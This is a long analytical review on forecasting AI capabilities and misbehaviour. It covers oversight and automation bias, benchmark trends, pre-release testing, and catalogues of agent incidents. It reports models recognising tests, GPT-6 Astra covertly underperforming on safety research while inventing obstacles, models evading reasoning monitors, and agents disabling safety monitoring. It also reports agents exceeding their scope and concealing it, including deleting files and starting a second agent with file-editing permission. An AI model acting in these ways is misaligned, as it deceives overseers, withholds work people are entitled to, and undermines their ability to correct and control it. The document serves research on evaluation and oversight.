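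Self-reports have meanwhile become more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR, which ran the survey, found that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. It also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. Only two had public work it could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains.

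### Checking work at or above one's own level

Someone who can't predict an AI system's failures may still catch them in the finished work. The main psychological obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

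*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 programmers could supervise a coding agent. Each programmer completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that an automatic check caught in two, and had a fault that the check missed in the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

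Programmers fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only seven programmers were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The researchers had planted a hidden fault in a third of the tasks. A reviewer at work may see many correct results in a row, and so could well be less alert than the programmers in the study.

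Programmers seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden fault came directly after one where the check had failed, they fixed the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that people become less vigilant after a stretch of reliable work.

Medicine is a harder test, because the AI may be better than the person checking it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials with doctors. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it, but took longer and had no clear advantage over GPT-4 alone. In the 2026 trial, AI helped doctors diagnose, but doctors with AI did not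 clearly do better than the AI alone.

A little arithmetic shows why it is hard to improve on a strong system. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors but also spoils a share *o* of its right answers. Together they are right in

$$a(1-o) + (1-a)\,d$$

of cases. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, which is about the programmers' rate, the reviewer helps only by spoiling fewer than 4.4% of its right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.4%. Review can still be worthwhile when the errors it catches are much more serious than the ones it introduces.

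Reviewers can also fail at checks that are well within their abilities. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which a filing cited precedents that didn't exist. Any lawyer can look up whether a case exists, but neither the lawyer who submitted the filing nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the fake precedents in an order that an appeals court later threw out. This kind of lapse is more likely when errors are rare. In one set of AI-written clinical summaries, 1.47% of sentences contained something invented, so a doctor would read about 68 sentences, on average, for each one that did.

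*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-generated research will be harder for reviewers to spot than human errors. They may not resemble the mistakes reviewers have learned to recognise, and training on human approval rewards work that looks right to a human judge. Reviewers may also hurry because there is so much work to check. The first two reasons are predictions, but there is some evidence of strain on reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data up to May 2026 on 22,000 developers, showing that time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer rose several times faster than individual output.

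### Predicting success task by task

If people's guesses go wrong in regular ways, better methods should be able to improve on them. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model that could often predict which answers would change a person's mind. Given one pair of questions where the person's mind changed and one where it didn't, the model ranked them correctly 81% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. Human generalisation therefore follows patterns, and a designer could try to correct for them, as Dreyfuss and Raux did by making their AI seem less human.

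Another approach replaces the human guess with a measurement. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sets out 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what other people think. The method has three main steps:

1. A language model rates each test question on every scale, using written rubrics. In the version that *Scales++* (2025) describes, ratings run from 0 to 5.
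2. Comparing these ratings with an AI system's results gives the system an ability level on each scale.
3. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from the ratings which questions the system gets right, then estimates its chance of success on new ones.

The assessor predicts well even on benchmarks and kinds of task it hasn't seen, which an average benchmark score can't do because it gives the same forecast for every question.

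One failure that Vafa and colleagues recorded shows why separate scales help. Meta's Llama 2 correctly answered a question about how households divide extra income between spending and saving, then got a short sum with nested brackets and minus signs wrong. To most people, the sum looks easier. Separate scales can record that the first question requires economic knowledge and the sum requires careful calculation, so success on one is weak evidence about the other. An observer with that information would not be surprised by the failure, even though the model itself would be no different. At least some capability unpredictability therefore comes from what the observer doesn't know, and better measurement can reduce it.

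Some failures will remain unpredictable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip a model from success to failure, yet assessors may well give two wordings of a question the same rating. They also cannot predict which tasks an agent will fail by chance. Nor can anyone rate at the start the demands that arise during a long job. In one case, a disk filled up and a coding agent had to judge which files it could delete.

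## How well trends and pre-release tests predict behaviour in use

An assessor predicts how an existing system will do on a particular task. Governments and companies also have to plan for systems that don't yet exist, and they do this mostly by extending past trends. Developers deciding whether to release a finished model rely mostly on tests.

### Why averages are easier to forecast

Average performance across many tasks is much easier to forecast than performance on any one of them. Suppose that no model can yet do any of 100 tasks, and that each task independently has a 20% chance of becoming solvable within a year. A forecaster can expect about 20 tasks to become solvable and be roughly 95% sure that the number will be between 12 and 28. The best guess for each task is that it will stay unsolved, and about 20 of those 100 guesses will be wrong.

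Real tasks are not independent, because a new training method can make many of them solvable at once, and the average can then jump too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows both steady growth and such a change. According to Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Starting from the 136.6 scored by the first of these, o1-mini, that rate gives 161 for June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

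Epoch AI fitted the trend to these same scores, so the match is weaker evidence of predictive accuracy than it seems. A fairer test is to extend the trend from an earlier date. The best model of June 2024 scored 130, and models that don't reason before answering improved by about 6 points a year. Extending that rate for two years would have given a predicted top score of 142, about 20 points too low.

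The newer trend has also started to mispredict scores. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The trend line from o1-mini would have reached only 167 by then, so at 14 points a year the score came about six months early. The previous record, 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, was also above the line. Two high scores suggest that progress has sped up, but they are too few to establish a new rate.

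Even an accurate forecast of the index is a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular kind of work. GPT-5.5 scores higher on the index than Gemini 3.5 Flash (158.7 against 154.4), but when Rabanser and colleagues ran both as agents on GAIA's research questions, GPT-5.5 solved 63% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79%. Some of that difference may come from the scaffold they used, but operators also have to choose a scaffold, so it can affect their results too.

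### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers once argued over whether anyone could forecast individual abilities. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted them.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is

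$$p^{10}$$

Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with independent probability *p*, and an answer counts only if all ten digits are right. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. A developer who gave credit for each correct digit would have seen steady improvement.

The reply is right about what developers can measure, and those measurements can give them some warning. But a user who needs a sum can't use an answer with even one wrong digit, so for users the ability does arrive quickly. Similarly, an agent that has to get every step of a long task right can quickly start completing the task, even if its accuracy on each step improves gradually.

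### Time horizons

METR's time horizons also average over many tasks, and they have grown exponentially since 2019. The estimated growth rate depends on the tasks and the starting date. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time used. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Two years of doubling every 165 days would raise that to about 105 hours, while doubling every 131 days would raise it to about 235. The starting point is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

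Agents are also becoming too capable for the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the newest models fail few of those tasks. METR added the warning on 8 May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The page had logged no further updates when Metavert read METR's data on 6 October. The best-known trend in AI autonomy therefore had no published data points for the models needed to test it.

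A horizon also does not show which tasks an agent will finish. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knew only the horizon could not predict which tasks belonged to which group or how the next attempt at a mixed one would end.

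### The evaluation gap

Test results often fail to predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use, even though testing a finished model seems more direct than relying on trends. This mismatch is called the evaluation gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

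Test results can differ from behaviour in use for several reasons, and fixing one problem may not help with another. The test tasks may be unlike real ones, or the software around the model may change. A test may have too few runs to catch rare behaviour. A model may also act differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Capability tests tend to use tidier tasks than those in people's jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole. It also judges agents against the time a task takes skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would usually finish faster, so this makes agents look better than they would beside experienced employees.

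Safety tests often use harder cases than ordinary users produce. One of OpenAI's standard tests consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses but are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will run into them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases where a type of misbehavior changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 from one OpenAI model to the next. Results on the hard prompts had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about the rate expected from chance.

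Changing the software can alter test results even when the tasks stay the same. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores around the model's launch, and that some experts suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of re-running tests under different conditions to get the best score. Users with different tools and settings may not get the same performance, even if every published score is accurate.

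### What a clean test can rule out

Tests with realistic tasks and software can still be too small. If an act has probability *p* on each run, its chance of never appearing in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

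| Runs without the act | Upper 95% bound on its rate | Cases this would allow in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

These are upper bounds on how often models misbehave, not estimates, and the true rate may be zero. But 1,000 test runs would almost certainly miss an act with a one in 100,000 chance per task, and that act would happen about 100 times over ten million tasks in deployment.

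The rule also holds only if the grader notices every case. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Readers also can't apply the rule without knowing *n*. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune that GPT-6 Astra's system card, the document describing its tests, omitted the number of items in OpenAI's internal test for made-up answers.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

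No developer can run every new model tens of millions of times before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a smaller test. The method estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a bad response, called the prompt's elicitation probability, whereas an ordinary test records only whether each response was bad. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary test with one response per prompt will almost certainly record a refusal.

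Their method works like this:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each of several hundred prompts. One way is to sample many responses. A cheaper way is to calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful text.
2. Take the ten highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve to them and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. The curve is

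$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where the data determine *C* and *k*. For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 1,000. The left side of the equation is then 9.21 for the first group and 6.91 for the second, so it shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in *n*. Two more such steps bring it to 3.89. The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore produce the behavior about 2% of the time, although no prompt in the test came close to that.

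Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the share was 72%. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so the misses could be very large. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind of error, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

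They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. On multiple-choice questions, their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error grew to 0.14 when no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Choosing between two written options may not resemble what an agent does with real tools.

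Jones and colleagues' method assumes that prompts in use come from the same mix as prompts in the test, and they did not examine what happens when the mix differs. It can change because attackers adapt to a new model and ordinary users give it new work once they learn what it can do. A new model also has different probabilities of producing a behaviour in response to each prompt, so a curve fitted to the old model may not fit it. Their longest extrapolation was by a factor of a thousand, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would require a factor of a million.

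The curve describes how likely each starting prompt is to produce a bad response. In a long run, however, the trigger may arise only during the job, as when a full disk led one agent to delete weeks of computation.

### Models that recognise a test

More runs don't help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by having a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of the model's work and identify which came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of records from real use. It seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

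A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one while working. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment. They found none on the mathematics and coding benchmarks. In tests designed to provoke scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of the model's own aims, such statements appeared in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use. Recognition was therefore most common in the tests where it could distort the results most, since recognising a mathematics test does not give the model the answer.

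Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation much more than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The true increase may be larger, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Transformer also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that the model's recognition of tests made Apollo's tests much less informative. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, records even more signs of test recognition.

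This makes good results harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. One of the main ways to find out is to read its reasoning, and OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that do this, mostly in tests that instructed them to.

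### The same work under another name

A model's behaviour can also depend on what a task appears to be for. OpenAI described a case in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, quoted at length in the thezvi blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

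OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks to find out whether the framing was responsible. The code in each pair was technically identical, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, and only the names, comments and documentation differed. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol completed essentially the same share under both.

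Open refusals explain little of the gap. It was 5 percentage points without them, and 4.7 after OpenAI also removed runs in which the model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. The poor work is therefore linked to the doubts, but the doubts may not have caused it, because removing those runs could also have removed the tasks that were hardest for other reasons.

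Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. Some of the tasks involved training models to evade monitors, and a person might reasonably object to those too. But if the model had objected openly, the researchers would have known that they needed a different model or plan.

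In everyday use by staff, Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably too low, because most of the underperformance in the experiment occurred without such an explicit decision. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work, but OpenAI could not identify the exact cause.

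An evaluator who tested Astra only on the capabilities version would have overestimated how much of the safety version it would complete, even with the same code and a large sample. OpenAI built the paired test only after people noticed something wrong during ordinary work.

### Replaying real conversations before release

One way to make tests more realistic is to base them on real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data, removed identifying information, and deleted the old model's last response. They then had a model awaiting release write a new one. An automatic grader measured how often the new responses contained misbehaviour, and the researchers used this rate as their forecast for the model's first weeks of use. After release, they used the same grader to measure the actual rate.

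OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied its method to about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, covering August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 types of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use or producing banned sexual content, before looking at the outcomes. For earlier models, they made the comparison in retrospect. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

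Replaying conversations was best at predicting large changes. Across 13 cases, it predicted the direction of change 12 times, while the hard prompts did so 7 times. It would also have caught a new form of misbehavior in GPT-5.1 before release. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. The replayed conversations also looked realistic. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

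However, a much simpler forecast, that each type of misbehavior would stay as common as it was with the previous model, did nearly as well on GPT-5.4. It was closer than the replay method on 9 of the 20 types, and the replay method had no advantage in the overall score. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. The replay forecast was better for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by at least half.

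Williams and colleagues registered only their first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. They then improved their method and registered a second set in April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the observed rates. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the forecasts they used for comparison. Both corrections made the replay method look worse, which is some reassurance about their honesty.

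The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the reason, the team replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations using the same model. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in real use, but this one didn't. Differences between the simulated and real software caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, at least between these similar models. A model with major new abilities or tools might change people's requests much more.

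For a typical type of misbehavior, the rate varied more over the weeks of a single model's use than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes edits a model's standing instructions after release, so the variation may not come from the model itself. Whatever the cause, a forecast that is correct for a model's first few weeks can later become outdated even if no new model is released.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't repeat the exercise because they have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly indicated which would misbehave less, which is better than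 chance but weak support for a decision about release.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of files, networks and services at that moment, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore replayed 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with coding agents, using another language model to imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had no other information, a second model asked which of two runs was real picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model was given the original run, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

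When GPT-5.4 replayed its own agent work in this environment, its rates of misbehavior were similar to the real ones. Forecasting a new model's behavior is harder, because a new model is more likely to take a different path and soon need tool responses that the original run never recorded. In most categories, the simulation forecast more misbehavior for GPT-5.5 than GPT-5.4 had shown.

Replaying past conversations is unlikely to reveal severe acts that almost never happen. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI still looks for such failures with tests that deliberately try to provoke them. These tests may find a dangerous act but can't establish how often it will happen in use.

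## Records of agents in real use

Evidence about how agents behave in real use comes mainly from developers' logs and from incident collections kept by other groups. The logs record ordinary work, but few outsiders can read them. The incident collections are often public but include only cases that somebody noticed and chose to report.

### How much people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January, while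 the number of users was doubling.

Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. But Anthropic acknowledges that this figure can't be compared directly with the length of a turn, because it measures how long tasks take people. Anthropic's records of how its own staff use Claude Code are better evidence. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

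By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for problems.

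That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with trouble. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also works only if trouble is visible in time. In the failed coding runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues examined, it often became visible only after the run could no longer be saved.

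Claude Code also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of the times it stopped, 35% were to have the user choose between approaches and 11% were to get approval before acting. These pauses help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so they don't catch mistakes it makes with confidence.

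Anthropic can see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, from agents that customers build on its models. In a sample of 998,481 calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people appeared least involved in the work that is hardest to predict. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was, so the true shares are probably lower. About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible.

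In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of projects showing signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Four collections of incidents

Usage data show how closely people supervise agents, but provide little information about how often agents act outside the scope their operator set without anyone instructing them to. Researchers use collections of incidents to study how common these unsanctioned actions are.

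METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely.

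Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own capability evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and METR believes that most of them happened in real use. These counts depend on how much each company publishes, and a company that publishes nothing adds no public cases, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

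METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases in its catalogue. But the catalogue would probably have missed an agent that had erased the evidence. By October, OpenAI had reported two cases in which agents weakened its monitoring, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

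*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is a much larger collection, built by searching X for cases of scheming that users posted between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The researchers found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, then discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 read those, including the screenshots, and scored 895 at 5 or more out of 9. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

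Secondary accounts differ on the number of transcripts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* puts it at over 18,000, about a tenth of the study's figure of 183,420. The study's figure counts posts that passed a deliberately loose filter, and fewer than one in 200 of them held up.

The 698 incidents include cases where an agent only acted against its user's wishes or only concealed something, so not all of them are scheming. Nearly three quarters got the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence or minor misbehavior. One scored 8 and none scored 9. Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, though some users permanently lost files.

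To check the scoring, two people and several AI models rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the people's combined ratings, while the two people scored 0.70 against each other. This agreement is respectable, but 52 posts are too few to rule out a small rate of false alarms. If Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged one innocent post in 500, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes.

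OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026 with six reports, starting a public page of its own cases. By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents, according to the Romanian news site Financiarul. Most had happened in May or June. OpenAI had just added four cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. Anyone who counted incidents by publication date would wrongly think they had tripled in a month.

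The page is also incomplete. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state alleged that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly, though the two counts may use different definitions. Sometimes a developer learns of an incident from someone else. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when Hugging Face told it days later.

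Older collections, such as the AI Incident Database, cover AI of every kind and draw heavily on news reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that this reliance on news favours deaths and other newsworthy harm over cases such as an agent ignoring an instruction and deleting a folder. Entries can also take months to appear, and what counts as one entry varies. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, gave the whole study of posts on X a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

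### The missing denominator

One authentic record is enough to prove that a behavior happens outside the laboratory. For example, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a record of an agent that was restricted to planning but reportedly started a second agent with permission to edit files. Such records are most useful for studying method unpredictability, because they show routes that nobody had thought to block. They also help in studying rare-act unpredictability, because millions of users will encounter acts that a test of a few thousand runs would miss. They show almost nothing about run-to-run unpredictability, because people seldom give the agent the same task again to see whether it repeats the act. They also show little about capability unpredictability, because simply failing at a task rarely counts as an incident.

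What the public collections can't supply is a rate. The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = N \times p \times r$$

where *N* is the number of tasks people give to agents, *p* is the chance of an unsanctioned action on each task, and *r* is the share of those actions that somebody notices and reports. Outsiders see only the product. With invented numbers, reports can rise fivefold while agents become safer:

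| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 10 million | 40 million |
| Chance of an unsanctioned action per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share noticed and reported | 5% | 12.5% |
| Reports | 50 | 250 |

In this example, each task is half as risky for the user, but society has to deal with twice as many incidents. Both facts matter, and the number of reports doesn't show either one.

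The incidents from X rose by almost the same factor, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this 4.9-fold rise with a 1.7-fold rise in posts that passed the first filter and a 1.3-fold rise in posts that combined AI with any negative reaction, so more complaining about AI can't account for the whole increase. But neither comparison measures how much people were using agents. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If total agent use also only doubled over the whole period, incidents relative to use would still have risen about 2.5-fold, and longer tasks, less supervision, better screenshots or worse behavior could each explain part of that rise. The researchers accept that greater use and greater attention may both have contributed.

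If experienced users stop reading each action before it happens, or agents get better at hiding what they did, *r* falls and a growing problem can look stable. Conversely, OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it should find more incidents even if its agents behave exactly as before.

Developers know how many tasks their agents attempt, so they can calculate a rate, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra's covert decisions to withhold help. But the rate includes only the cases that the developer's monitors detect.

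One way to estimate what monitors miss is to compare two independent ways of finding incidents. Suppose that a monitor flags 200 incidents and staff report 30, of which 24 are also among the monitor's 200. The monitor has caught 80% of the incidents that staff found. If it catches the same share of all incidents, the total is

$$\frac{200 \times 30}{24} = 250$$

Ecologists count fish in a lake in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if staff and the monitor miss the same incidents, which is likely when an agent conceals what it has done.

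### What counts as an incident, and who must report it

Even a complete count would depend on what people agree to call an incident. The US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) offered an official definition in October 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". The document therefore isn't only about machines smarter than people.

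Under this definition, a control incident is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls or measures must serve to set the task's scope or ensure human oversight, and they can be implicit. The event may happen in development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

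In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the incident, whereas the usual cybersecurity definition treats a computer system or its data as the target. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that the existing definitions didn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. For example, an agent that empties an archive using a password its operator gave it causes harm without breaking in.

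"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys instructions that someone hid in a web page, the agencies don't treat this as the main cause of a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive objects that this leaves a blind spot for companies that may become victims. The exclusion is still useful for studying unpredictability because it separates what agents do unprompted from what attackers make them do.

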